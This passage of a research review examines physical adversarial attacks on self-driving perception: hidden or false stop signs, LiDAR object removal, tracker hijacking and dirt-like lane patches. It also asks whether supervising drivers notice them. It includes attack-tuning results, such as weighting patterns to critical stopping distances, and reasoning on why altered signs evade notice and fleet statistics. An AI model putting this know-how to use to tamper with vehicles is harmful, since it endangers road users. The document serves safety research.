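
A false vehicle makes the car brake on an empty road. If the display shows the false vehicle, the supervisor can see from the road that it is a mistake, but the car will already have started braking. Without a display, the braking is as hard to interpret as braking caused by a stop sign flashed on a billboard. The frustum attack is even less obvious because the road and the display both show a car ahead, and only the displayed distance is wrong.

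After a removal attack, a pedestrian is in plain view but missing from the display. A supervisor watching the road may see the pedestrian early and still assume that the car will brake. At 60 km/h, gentle braking at 3.4 m/s² has to begin about 41 m before the pedestrian, and hard braking at 6 m/s² about 23 m before. The car covers the distance between those two points in 1.1 seconds so, as with the hidden stop sign, a supervisor who waits for the car to slow has only that long to react.

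A safety monitor who sees the raw LiDAR points might get an earlier clue of high-frequency removal, because part of the picture would turn into scattered dots. A display of only detected objects would show an empty road. A perspective shift could be easier to spot on that display, because cars and lane lines would all appear displaced in the same direction.

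## How far laboratory attacks carry over to traffic

Most success rates for attacks on cameras measure how often the perception system makes an error in a single frame. But to cause a dangerous manoeuvre, the errors have to last longer than the tracker's memory and occur while the car can still act on what it detects.

### From missed frames to a missed stop

Suppose a car is already tracking a stop sign, and its tracker drops an object only after 30 consecutive missed frames. An attack hides the sign in each frame with probability 0.9. If the frames are independent, the chance that the next 30 all miss the sign is

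0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042

or about 4%. A longer approach gives the attack more chances to produce such a run. Over 45 frames, which take a little over two seconds at 20 frames a second, the chance of 30 consecutive misses somewhere is about 11%.

Yunhan Jia, Yantao Lu and colleagues made a similar argument in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019), about a tracker that keeps an object for two seconds after detection fails, which is 60 frames at 30 frames a second. They concluded that an attack on detection alone would need a success rate above 98%, which no published attack had reached. Even at 98%, if each frame were independent, the detector would miss the object in 60 consecutive frames only 30% of the time.

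Consecutive frames are correlated. At 30 mph, a car moves only 67 cm between frames, so a sign 30 m away looks almost the same from one frame to the next, and a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. In the extreme case, the attack hides the sign either for the whole approach or not at all, and a 90% miss rate per frame means a 90% chance of missing the sign throughout. In a less extreme case, a missed frame might be followed by another miss 99% of the time. With the same 90% miss rate overall, the chance of 30 misses in a row is then 0.9 × 0.99²⁹, or 67%. If the frames were independent, it would be 4%. The chance of losing the sign therefore depends on how the misses cluster as well as on the miss rate per frame.

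The calculation also assumes that the tracker had already registered the sign. Apollo's tracker does this only after four consecutive detections. If the detector found the sign in only one frame in ten, the tracker would register it in about 0.4% of 45-frame approaches, again assuming independence. An attack that worked equally well at every distance might therefore never have to hide the sign long enough for the tracker to drop it. The success of real attack patterns varies much more with distance, and the distance at which they fail can matter more than their average success rate.

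Wang and colleagues showed this by putting the detection rates they had measured on printed signs into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control. They compared Eykholt's method for detectors with versions adjusted to the way a car approaches a sign. At constant speed, a sign looks small in most frames, and the number of frames at each apparent size *s* is proportional to 1/*s*². Earlier attackers had weighted all sizes equally. One adjustment corrected the weighting, and the other concentrated on distances at which the car could detect the sign and still stop.

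| Pattern tested on YOLO v2 | Frames hidden, all distances | Hidden at 15–20 m | Hidden at 10–15 m | Runs past the stop line at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.2% | 65.4% | 23.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Corrected weighting | 74.2% | 99.3% | 51.2% | 9 of 10 |
| Critical distances | 78.6% | 98.7% | 57.8% | 10 of 10 |
| Both adjustments | 87.8% | 100% | 88.0% | 10 of 10 |

The first adjustment raised the average by only three percentage points, but the car went from always stopping in time to almost never doing so. Attacks with both adjustments caused violations in an average of about 70% of runs across three detectors, at speeds where the original versions caused none.

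How hard the car can brake also affects the result, because a car that can brake harder has longer to detect the sign. In a separate test at 35 mph with Apollo's tracker settings, an older attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20% of runs when the car braked at 3.4 m/s², and in none when it braked at 6 m/s².

The failure of older stop-sign attacks does not extend to every object. An existing attack that hides pedestrians with a patterned T-shirt was more effective, causing collisions in about 47% of simulated runs without any adjustment and in 82% after adjustment.

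Within each 5 m stretch of road, these simulations dropped detections at random, as if the frames were independent. The original pattern hid the sign in 65.4% of frames at 15 to 20 m, so under this assumption the detector would miss it in six given frames in a row only 8% of the time. If some real approaches lost every frame in that stretch and others lost none, the figure would be 65%. This simplification may partly explain why the simulations found that older attacks had no effect on driving.

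### What researchers have simulated and driven

For years, few researchers tested whether their attacks changed how the vehicle drove. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers, mostly from 2017 to 2021, and counted 63 attacks and defences. Only 16 of these were tested for their effect on the vehicle's behaviour. For camera object detection, the most studied target, the share tested this way was 7.4%. By comparison, every attack study in an earlier review of drone security had tested the whole system.

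Cost explains part of the difference, since a self-driving research vehicle costs about $250,000 and needs a safe place to drive. The review lists only three studies that tested driving on real vehicles: Nassi's phantom tests, Jing's lane tests and an attack on radar. Another eight used simulation.

Shen and colleagues then ran three well-known stop-sign attacks (ShapeShifter, Eykholt's method for detectors and Zhao's hiding attack) on a complete simulated car. They tried 45 combinations of light, weather and speed, with speeds from 10 to 30 mph. ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 m, but it made the car overrun the stop line only at 10 mph, and the other two attacks never did. The attacks mostly failed because the car's tracker had registered the sign from farther away and was still tracking it when the pattern began to work.

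Driving slowly helped the ShapeShifter attack because it gave the tracker more frames in which to lose the sign. On cars that store signs, driving slowly hinders such an attack. A test at one speed can therefore overstate or understate the attack's success, depending on whether the car stores signs.

To check the simulator, the team compared simulated detections of a ShapeShifter sign with detections from 20 real drives, and the correlation averaged 0.75. The comparison supports the simulated detections for this attack, but it does not show whether a real car would brake as the simulated one did.

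Jia and colleagues designed an attack on the tracker itself, which briefly removes the box around a car and creates another slightly to the side. The tracker matches the new box to the same car, estimates that the car is moving sideways and keeps predicting that movement after the attack ends. On 20 recorded clips with digital patches, the attack needed two or three frames on average to succeed. It succeeded in nearly every case when it altered three frames, while attacks that only hid the car succeeded in at most 25%.

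With the recommended settings, the false track can last two seconds, while the tracker picks up the real car again after 0.2 seconds of normal detection. At 30 mph, the following car covers about 27 m in two seconds and less than 3 m in 0.2 seconds. The more serious danger may therefore be a parked car that seems to pull out and causes an emergency stop. The test ended at the tracker's output, so it does not show whether a car would have stopped. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) likewise reports that tracking makes attacks harder but does not prevent carefully designed ones.

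Some more recent work has not closed this gap. In 2025, Chen and colleagues re-evaluated attacks and defences using OpenPilot's production network, but only on recorded video, and tested stop-sign detection on still images. They altered all the images digitally. In the video, they computed changes to the car ahead for each frame, which a printed sticker cannot reproduce. Because the video was recorded, the network's errors could not affect how the car carrying the camera moved.

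The strongest attack caused an average error of 34 m for cars within 20 m and about 8 m for cars between 20 and 80 m away. Overestimating the distance by 34 m could be dangerous if the error lasted, but in traffic the following car would speed up, the view would change and the attack would have to keep working on the new images. The defences were also tested on recorded frames, so a smaller error does not show that a defence would have prevented a crash. No single defence worked against every attack.

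### Changing viewpoints and simpler sabotage

Some early researchers doubted that physical attacks could work on a moving car. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, roughly equivalent to viewing a full-size sign from 2 m and 5 m. The YOLO detector found signs altered by one method 45% as often as unaltered prints at the shorter distance, and 96% as often at the longer distance because the camera could no longer resolve the fine pattern. An approaching car's camera captures a sign at many sizes, so the researchers expected the car to misread the sign only over a short stretch and make the right decision most of the time.

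Their results were more mixed than the title suggests. One pattern, designed against a classifier, became more effective as distance increased, cutting detection from 70% of the normal rate to 23%. The detector also found only about 30% of unaltered prints at 1.5 m, which makes comparisons at that distance less reliable. The attacks had not been designed to work from many viewpoints, and the team asked whether anyone could make a pattern that would.

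Before the end of the year, three of the same four researchers reported physical objects that fooled two standard detectors, though the changes had to be large (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). This refuted the claim that there was no need to worry, but changing viewpoints remained a problem for attackers. Patterns designed for many distances still fail at some of them, which is why the simulated cars kept stopping.

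Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, raised an objection that applies even to attacks that work perfectly. Someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down. These methods take no knowledge of machine learning, and they work from every angle, in any light and on any camera. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack a sign they should have, so a car that cannot cope with a missing stop sign is unsafe even if nobody attacks it.

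They mainly criticised research on defences against imperceptible changes, which they thought few real attackers would bother to make. But they applied the argument to visible stickers too, since computing a pattern still takes more effort than finding a bag. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, adds that a self-driving car that misses a stop sign will still detect cross traffic and brake. This is reasonable if the crossing car is visible early enough, but Ismail cites no test of it. This safeguard also offers little protection if the attack hides the crossing car itself.

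### Why an attacker might still choose a pattern

A missing sign misleads people as well as machines, so somebody is likely to report it. A sign altered with a pattern can affect one kind of car while every human driver stops as usual. Because the junction seems to work normally, the pattern may stay in place much longer than a bag over the sign would. Passers-by have even less to report when the attack uses infrared light, because they can't see it.

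Deniability is a weaker advantage. A sticker can pass for vandalism and a patch for a road repair, but a sign that someone has knocked down can also pass for storm damage. Attacks that use light are more deniable because they leave no trace.

An attack that rarely works on any one car can still be dangerous if many cars encounter it. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the sceptical paper, took a different view in one section of it. He argued that how often errors occur on ordinary data is a poor guide to security, which also depends on whether errors are easy to find, highly repeatable and common to many models. A fleet of cars with the same software is an obvious example. Suppose a pattern on a sign causes a dangerous manoeuvre in only 4% of approaches, and 100 susceptible cars pass it each day. The attacker can expect four such manoeuvres a day and, if the approaches are independent, has a 98%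 chance of at least one. Removing the sign instead would affect every car, but only until someone replaced it.

Tests on moving vehicles have also weakened the argument that changing viewpoints defeat physical attacks. Jia and colleagues report that Zhao's stickers succeeded 72% of the time on real roads with a car travelling at a steady 30 km/h. This figure measures the effect on detection rather than on driving, and a tracker could have compensated for many of the missed detections. Lasers have since removed objects from the LiDAR data of a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h. On cars already on sale, however, attacks meant to hide objects mostly failed, while false signs usually worked. The Camry's collisions came from injected lane detections, not a real patch.

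Motion alone does not defeat these attacks. Gilmer's objection holds up better, at least for an attacker who only wants cars to miss a stop sign and does not care who notices. It applies less to attacks that make a car brake suddenly or leave its lane while the road looks normal to everyone else. An attacker could also do this by putting up a real stop sign or painting a real line, but human drivers would see and react to them.

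### The record on public roads

As of late 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a malicious physical adversarial attack on a vehicle in traffic. The known attacks on production cars, including those by Tencent, McAfee and Nassi's team, were research demonstrations.

People do interfere with robotaxis, but by simpler means than laboratory attacks. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who pulled in front of Waymo robotaxis, surrounded them with cones and threw eggs at them, seven times in October alone. Waymo put the total cost of the incidents at about $2,000. The district attorney's office did not press charges because it found no damage. The man exploited a driving rule without causing a perception error, since the cars identified the cones correctly and treated the area as closed, as programmed.

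Perception can also fail when nobody intends it to. Striped fences and reflective surfaces can cause misreadings, and Gilmer and colleagues add the example of shirts printed with road signs, which many shops sell. If flare from emergency lights contributed to any of the Tesla crashes into parked emergency vehicles, those were unintended failures too, because the lights were there to warn people.

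An isolated attack could easily be mistaken for one of these accidents. To confirm an attack, investigators would need evidence that someone had altered the scene and a record of what the car detected then. The manufacturer usually controls the detection data, and a driver who saw nothing odd would have no reason to look for either kind of evidence. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that no attack has happened, but better evidence that attacks are not frequent, since repeated failures at one place would be harder to overlook. The Denver incidents also fit Gilmer's prediction about attackers' choices, because ordinary traffic cones were enough to trap the cars.

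## Whether drivers recognise that the car is being misled

To correct a silent failure, a driver has to read the road correctly and also realise that the car may be misreading it. Recognising that someone altered the road on purpose is a separate judgement, which matters more for what the driver does afterwards than for the immediate response. Security analyses sometimes assume that a driver who has one of these abilities has them all. In *Crash Course*, Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024) argue that attackers without access to the car's model will be easier to detect, so a Level 3 driver can take over. Their argument is conceptual and does not draw on tests of drivers. In surveys, people easily recognised an altered sign and expected the car to recognise it too. Other people who watched a car go wrong attributed the error to ice.

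### Reading an altered sign and predicting the car

Garcia, Mishler and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers' Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems*, showed students at Old Dominion University in Virginia two pictures of the same stop sign. One was clean, and the other had a translucent, multicoloured film over it, computed with Eykholt's method. For each picture, the students rated two statements from 1 (low agreement) to 5 (high agreement). The researchers did not tell them that the second sign was an attack. Of the 281 students, 205 passed both attention checks, and these were their average ratings:

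| Statement | Clean sign | Altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| I think this image shows a stop sign | 4.96 | 4.92 |
| Current AI technology will classify it as a stop sign | 4.50 | 4.15 |

The film barely affected the students' own reading of the sign. They expected it to cause the AI more trouble, but were still confident that the AI would recognise the sign (4.15 out of 5). Students who said they understood AI well were no more sceptical about the altered sign than the others. Those who trusted AI more for automated driving were somewhat more likely to expect it to recognise the altered sign, with a correlation of 0.27.

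The team then tested more signs in *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs* (Garcia, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 230 people online and analysed the answers of 166 licensed drivers. They used two pictures each of 11 kinds of sign, from stop signs to roundabout signs, and made four versions of every picture. One was clean, one had a visible physical-style attack, and one had an almost invisible digital attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the pixels in many small steps. For the fourth, they scrambled the pixels so that neither a person nor a machine should recognise the sign. Each driver rated all 88 pictures twice on a 7-point scale, once for their own ability to recognise the sign and once for the AI's.

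The average rating was 6.16 for both clean signs and the invisible PGD attack, 6.15 for the visible attack and 2.54 for scrambled pictures. These figures combine the ratings that drivers gave themselves and the AI. Across all the pictures, drivers rated the AI only 0.15 points lower than themselves, and this gap did not vary significantly between versions, so the AI's own average for attacked signs must have been about 6.1. Drivers were no more sceptical about the visible attack than the invisible one, although the researchers had expected them to be.

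Participants may have judged the AI's ability to recognise images by their own. They expected scrambled pictures to be hard for both themselves and the AI to recognise, and they rated signs they considered important for safety as easier for both. A sign's importance does not in itself make it easier for a network to classify, but people may have seen the important signs more often.

The high ratings in the 2025 study are weaker evidence that people read signs well than they first suggest. The statement always named the sign in the picture, so someone who agreed every time would have been right about every recognisable picture. The low ratings for scrambled pictures show that most participants were not doing this. But the researchers did not ask whether anyone had noticed the attacks. Someone who gave the AI a high rating could have seen nothing unusual, or could have seen the alteration and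 thought it harmless.

People also usually read the scene correctly when an attacker creates a false sign. Ma and colleagues showed 121 people various attack images, including the researchers' own logo-like pictures, which a detector mistakes for a sign. Only 21% saw those pictures as a normal sign. But 68% identified a stop sign in an image from an older attack that included the word "STOP", which suggests that people rely heavily on the text. The researchers also asked whether each image was likely to appear in daily life, but not whether a car might stop for it.

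### Dirt that looks harmless

A patch that attacks lane detection can look like ordinary dirt, so a driver may notice it without thinking it important. Sato and colleagues tested this with 100 people who had driving experience, 79% of whom had used a lane-centring system. They were asked to imagine that such a system was steering their car along a local road. They saw still frames from the driver's position at 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 second before the car would leave its lane, and said for each whether they would take over. In the last frame, the patch was about to affect the steering.

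The team showed participants three versions of the dirty patch and, for comparison, a plain patch without the pattern. At 2.5 seconds, the reaction time the team assumed, fewer than 15% would have taken over for either of the two less visible versions, and fewer than 20% for the most visible one. The rate for the plain patch was similar to the rates for the two less visible versions, so in those versions the pattern made people hardly more likely to intervene.

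The team accepted only people who would leave the automation on when the road had no patch, which excluded the most cautious drivers and could have lowered these rates. Asking participants at every frame whether they would take over could have raised them, since nobody asks drivers this on a real journey. Sato and colleagues expected even lower rates in practice, because highway patches are farther away and harder to notice, and because the digitally inserted patches may have looked unnatural. With only 100 participants, a rate of 15% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the survey could have missed a small effect of the pattern.

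A participant who chose not to take over may have missed the pattern, or may have seen it and trusted the car to handle it. In *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023) asked separately about what people saw and what they expected. They showed 100 American car owners pictures of Sato's dirty patch, a ShapeShifter stop sign, and clean versions of both scenes. The owners rated whether the picture clearly showed the lane lines or a stop sign, whether the AI would detect them, and whether a human driver and the AI would each drive through safely.

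Participants gave the altered pictures lower ratings than the clean ones and rated the AI below human drivers. With the altered pictures, they trusted the AI more on the dirty road than at the stop sign, both to detect the markings and to drive safely. On average, they still rated the AI above the midpoint of the scale for both altered pictures.

In tests of driving software, however, the dirty patch affected driving far more reliably than ShapeShifter's sign did. Zhang and colleagues suggest in their conference slides that the public may have heard about research on altered stop signs. Another possible explanation is that people often drive over dirty or repaired asphalt without trouble.

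### Ice, software errors and attacks

The same 100 people then watched an 11-second video of a simulated drive. They had instructions to imagine that they were supervising the car. In the video shown to 57 of them, the car failed to recognise an altered stop sign and overshot it without hitting anything. In the video shown to the other 43, a dirty patch made the car swerve into an oncoming truck. Zhang and colleagues then asked what had happened and sorted the answers by theme:

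| Video | Participants' account | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | The car stopped at the sign | 54 of 57 |
| Stop sign | The AI did not stop, or a person intervened | 13 of 57 |
| Stop sign | The sign itself looked tampered with | 3 of 57 |
| Dirty road | The AI malfunctioned or was confused | 28 of 43 |
| Dirty road | The condition of the road played a part | 24 of 43 |
| Dirty road | The AI misread the lane lines | 19 of 43 |

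One answer could contain several themes, and at least ten participants must have said both that the car stopped and that the AI failed or a person intervened. One wrote that the AI had ignored the sign and the human had to stop the car. The number who thought the automation had handled the sign properly is therefore probably closer to 44 than to 54, still most of the group. Although a later question explicitly mentioned the stop-sign violation, 25 of the 57 participants gave answers suggesting that they did not understand why a driver would need to take over.

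The researchers note that human drivers often overshoot stop signs too, so participants may not have recognised the overshoot as an error. The swerve into the truck was much more obvious, and most of that group blamed the AI. Several took the patch for ice or a wet spot, and one thought black ice had made the car slide into the truck. When asked directly, participants did not attribute either failure to an intentional attack. They thought the crash on the dirty road was more likely to be an accident than the overshoot at the stop sign was.

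The videos differed in outcome as well as in the kind of attack, so comparing them cannot show that lane errors are generally easier to recognise than sign errors. The crash in the lane video probably made a large difference. Trust in AI for driving fell among people who watched the crash, but not among those who watched the stop-sign video. Drivers may remain as confident as before after a silent failure that does no harm.

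Failing to suspect an attack is a reasonable mistake. In a hypothetical case, one unexpected swerve in 100,000 results from an attack, and a strange mark on the road is 100 times as likely in an attack as in any other swerve. A driver whose car swerves and who sees such a mark should still put the chance of an attack at only about 1 in 1,000. No attack on a vehicle in traffic has been publicly confirmed, so ice or a software fault will nearly always be the better guess.

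For the first second or two, what the driver thinks is the cause hardly matters, because a driver who suspects ice can still steer back into the lane. Afterwards, a driver who blames ice may slow down but leave lane centring on, and has no reason to report the patch. A driver who blames the software may report the car's behaviour but not the patch, so in both cases it stays on the road for the next car.

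### Why the surveys disagree

In the 2022 student survey and in Zhang's survey, people expected a visibly altered sign to cause the AI more trouble than a clean one. The 2025 survey found no such difference, and its absence is unlikely to be due to chance. The students rated the AI 0.35 points lower for the altered sign on a scale that spans 4 points, equivalent to about 0.5 points on the 7-point scale used in 2025. In the 2025 survey, the average of drivers' ratings of themselves and the AI was only 0.01 points lower for the visible attack than for clean signs. If the drivers' ratings of themselves did not change, their ratings of the AI fell by 0.02 points.

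The choice of pictures may explain much of the disagreement. The students rated only two pictures and Zhang's participants only four, so the difference between the clean and altered signs stood out. The 2025 participants rated 88 pictures twice, and a quarter of the pictures were scrambled. Next to a scrambled picture, an altered sign looks clear. The session also took 55 minutes on average, and the researchers acknowledge that fatigue may have affected the answers.

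The type of sign may also matter. The two surveys that found a difference both used a stop sign, the best-known target of such attacks. The 2025 averages covered 11 kinds of sign, which could have hidden any special suspicion of altered stop signs. The questions also differed. Zhang's participants rated whether a picture showed the lane lines "clearly", so they could rate the dirty road lower for its appearance even if they had no doubt where the lines were.

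The team's earlier abstract, *Human Perception of AI Capabilities in Identifying Malicious Roadway Signs* (Garcia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), seems to describe the same experiment. It reported that participants rated the AI slightly below themselves for clean signs and visible attacks, but not for PGD attacks. The 2025 analysis found no significant difference of this kind. The surveys agree better on overall confidence, since in all of them people expected the AI to cope with most altered signs.

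### How much of that confidence is warranted

Both of Garcia's papers conclude that people overestimate the AI. That conclusion depends on how often the AI would really have failed, and for this the papers cite Eykholt and colleagues, who found a 0% recognition rate on signs with the physical attack. But Eykholt's team tested research classifiers, not production cars. Garcia's participants rated "current AI technology", which the researchers left undefined to avoid influencing them. Anyone who pictured a car on sale was rating a different kind of system from the classifiers that scored 0%.

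Participants would often have been right to be highly confident that such a car could recognise an altered sign, because most hiding attacks failed on production cars. The PGD signs are even weaker evidence of overestimation. PGD alters an image file, but a car has to photograph a real sign, and its camera may not resolve such a fine pattern. Participants who gave the AI a 6 out of 7 may have overestimated a classifier that received the altered file and still have been right about a car on the road.

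An average success rate can also mislead an individual driver. One production car recognised a stop sign under every altered pattern, while another missed it under some of them. A driver would have been right to trust the first car fully, but doing the same in the second would have been dangerous, and neither driver could have told from the sign which car they had.

Drivers' confidence that a car will recognise an altered sign is also not evidence of whether they think a false sign could fool it. False signs worked much better than altered ones on production cars. None of the surveys included a question about whether a car might stop for a picture that resembles a logo, so they do not show whether drivers would expect it.

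The surveys give better evidence that people cannot tell which scenes will cause the AI trouble, a conclusion that does not depend on an exact failure rate. In 2025, drivers gave almost the same ratings to signs with no attack, an invisible attack and a visible attack. Zhang's participants distinguished between two attacks, but they trusted the AI more with the one that had a stronger effect on driving software. Their confidence may often have matched how well a production car handles altered signs, but it would not have helped them decide when to watch the car more closely.

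### From pictures to the driver's seat

A person rating a still picture can take as long as they like and is asked specifically about the sign or the lane lines. A driver has to notice the same detail unprompted, at a distance and among everything else on the road. High ratings for still pictures therefore show that people can recognise an altered sign, but not how often they would notice the alteration while driving.

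Zhang's results suggest that the difference is large. Participants had rated the altered stop sign lower than the clean one in still pictures, but when a similar sign appeared in the video minutes later, only 3 of the 57 viewers mentioned anything wrong with it. Some of the others may have noticed the alteration but thought it unimportant, since the question asked only what had happened. The researchers also acknowledge that the sign's size, distance and angle in the video may have made the alteration hard to see. Both explanations would also apply to a real drive. The viewers knew they were taking part in a survey about automated driving and had just seen a picture of an altered sign, so an ordinary driver might be even less likely to notice one.

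A more recent experiment directly tested whether people notice an attack. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), in its 2026 version, describes an attack in which sunlight passes through openings in a roadside canopy or fence. The light forms bright stripes inside the shadow, and lane-detection software treats them as lane lines. In a real-world test, the stripes made a car with a Comma 3X driver-assistance device leave its lane and hit a barrier. Under simulated driving conditions, 83.6% of participants failed to detect the pattern. The other 16.4% did not necessarily recognise a threat to the car, partly because some might also have reported an ordinary shadow as suspicious.

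Sato's survey casts doubt on the paper's assumption that drivers will take over if an attack is obvious, and that an attacker therefore has to make the pattern inconspicuous. The most visible version of the dirty patch had dense white marks across the lane, yet most participants would have left the automation on even in the last frame before the patch took effect. Drivers can see a pattern clearly and still have no reason to act, because they do not expect dirt on the road to affect the steering.

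None of these surveys measured whether a person could regain control of a moving car. The participants had no steering wheel or pedals, which is why Li, Gao and colleagues used a driving simulator in *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*. The surveys also directed participants' attention to each scene, whereas a supervising driver has to keep watching the road through hours in which the car makes no mistakes.

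## Why supervising drivers stop watching

A Level 2 driver has to watch the road even while the car steers and controls its speed. The car rarely makes a mistake, so a phone, a navigation screen or food can seem more pressing. Decades ago, psychologists found that people supervising automated cockpit systems often missed failures. Researchers disagree about whether these people were checking too little or sensibly saving their attention for other work. An altered sign can surprise even a sensible driver, because it concentrates the risk in a place the driver has no reason to check.

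### How steady automation loses our attention

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people ran a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions. They were also supposed to notice any malfunctions the routine missed. The share of malfunctions it caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every 10 minutes for others.

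After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. Some of the constant reliability levels were low, so high reliability was not the only reason people checked less. Changes in reliability may have repeatedly reminded people that the routine could fail.

The participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the routine's reliability was steady. They had trouble detecting failures when they also had to track and manage fuel.

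This result is central to the attention account of complacency in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments. People have limited attention to share among their tasks, and it drifts towards manual tasks because those go wrong as soon as people neglect them, while automated tasks usually carry on unattended. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

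In the simulated cockpit, the researchers assigned the competing tasks, whereas a Level 2 car takes over the driver's main manual tasks and leaves the driver to find others. A driver who only watched the car might therefore detect its failures well, as the participants did when they had no other task. But the participants' half-hour sessions contained enough failures for the researchers to measure detection, while a driver may go for months without seeing the car make a serious error.

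People are more likely to miss hazards when hazards are rare, even if they are looking for them. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites two laboratory studies in which people watched very short clips of driving scenes. In one, half the scenes contained a hazard, and people needed to see less than half a second of video to reach 80% accuracy. In the other, only 1% of scenes contained a hazard, and people missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials. The studies had different designs, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of rarity exactly. Neither study involved automation, but a driver waiting for a rare perception error faces a similar task.

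### When checking less is the right policy

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missed failures do not prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch can't look at all of them at once, so they will miss some failures even with the best checking routine. If a system rarely fails, the best routine may be to check it rarely. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal monitor would check and then show that the person checked less often.

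A simple model shows what the ideal depends on. Suppose a check costs the driver *c* in attention taken from other things. The car misreads a sign with probability *p*, a check catches the error with probability *q*, and an uncaught error costs *L*. Checking the sign is then worthwhile if

*pqL* > *c*

If the car misreads 1 sign in 10,000 and a check always catches the error, checking every sign is worthwhile only if an uncaught error is more than 10,000 times as bad as the effort of one check. A misread speed limit on an empty road may fall far below that threshold, but a missed stop sign at a busy junction could far exceed it, so a low error rate alone does not justify looking away. A driver who glances at the road also sees pedestrians, brake lights and debris, so the glance is worth more than a check on one sign.

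*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this kind of reasoning to earlier data from a flight simulation. It scored how efficiently participants divided their attention and compared them with an ideal monitor. People with steady, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, as the complacency account predicts. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so.

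The model supports only part of Moray and Inagaki's case. It suggests that researchers were too quick to blame complacency for poor detection. But in the task it modelled, the best way to divide attention did not depend on how reliable the automation was, so high reliability was no reason to check less. The best division does depend on the penalties the modeller assigns, and those for a car at 70 mph are very different from those in a computer exercise.

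### One altered sign among millions of readings

Averages can hide an attack even from a driver who follows the ideal policy. Suppose a car misreads 1 sign in 10,000 at random, and its driver passes 20 signs a day. Over a year, the driver passes 7,300 signs and can expect 0.73 errors. The chance of no errors is 0.9999⁷³⁰⁰, or 48%, so the system would look perfect to nearly half of such drivers after a year.

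Suppose there are a million of these cars. Together they read 20 million signs a day and make about 2,000 random errors. An attacker then alters one sign so that all of these cars misread it. If 100 of them pass it each day, the fleet's daily errors rise to about 2,100. The error rate at that sign is now 100%, but the fleet's average has risen only from 1 in 10,000 to 1.05 in 10,000, which a driver could never notice and a manufacturer might easily overlook.

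That makes checking the altered sign far more valuable. If the harm from an uncaught error is 1,000 times the burden of a check, the average benefit of checking is a tenth of that burden for an ordinary sign and 1,000 times that burden for the altered one. An ideal monitor who knew about the alteration would check that sign every time, but the driver doesn't know which sign it is.

A long run of correct readings does not help a driver find an attacked sign. After 1,000 correct readings in a row, the driver could be about 95% confident that the car's random error rate is below 0.3%, but that rate applies to the next sign only if it is like the previous thousand, and the attacker has made sure that it isn't. Experience of a particular place can help. A commuter who sees the car misread a sign on Monday may watch the car more closely there on Tuesday, but someone driving through for the first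 time has no such experience.

Drivers who instead checked only the signs and markings that look odd would miss some attacks. In the surveys described earlier, people could not tell which scenes would cause the AI trouble, and an infrared pattern leaves the sign looking normal. Ordinary dirt and graffiti are also so common that a driver who suspected every mark would be checking constantly.

Most altered signs failed to fool the production cars that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested, so a sign that fools every passing car is a worst case.

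A driver may check enough for the average risk but far too little for the risk at such a sign, and the car would then run the stop sign. Whether the driver is complacent depends on which of these risks the checking should match. On Moray and Inagaki's argument, it would be unfair to blame the driver for checking too little at that sign, because only the attacker knew about the higher risk.

### What drivers do over a month

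Cameras inside cars show that many drivers look for something else to do. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent 29 Boston-area drivers a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The researchers came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab. The Pilot Assist system kept the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, but drivers were supposed to keep their hands on the wheel and remained responsible for driving.

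The drives took place between 2016 and 2019. Volvo dealers updated the software twice in that time, so the researchers analysed the drivers in three groups. They used video of highway driving above 25 mph to record how often each driver used a phone or the car's controls, ate, groomed or handled objects. The table shows the share of driving time these activities took up.

| Group | Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
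|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

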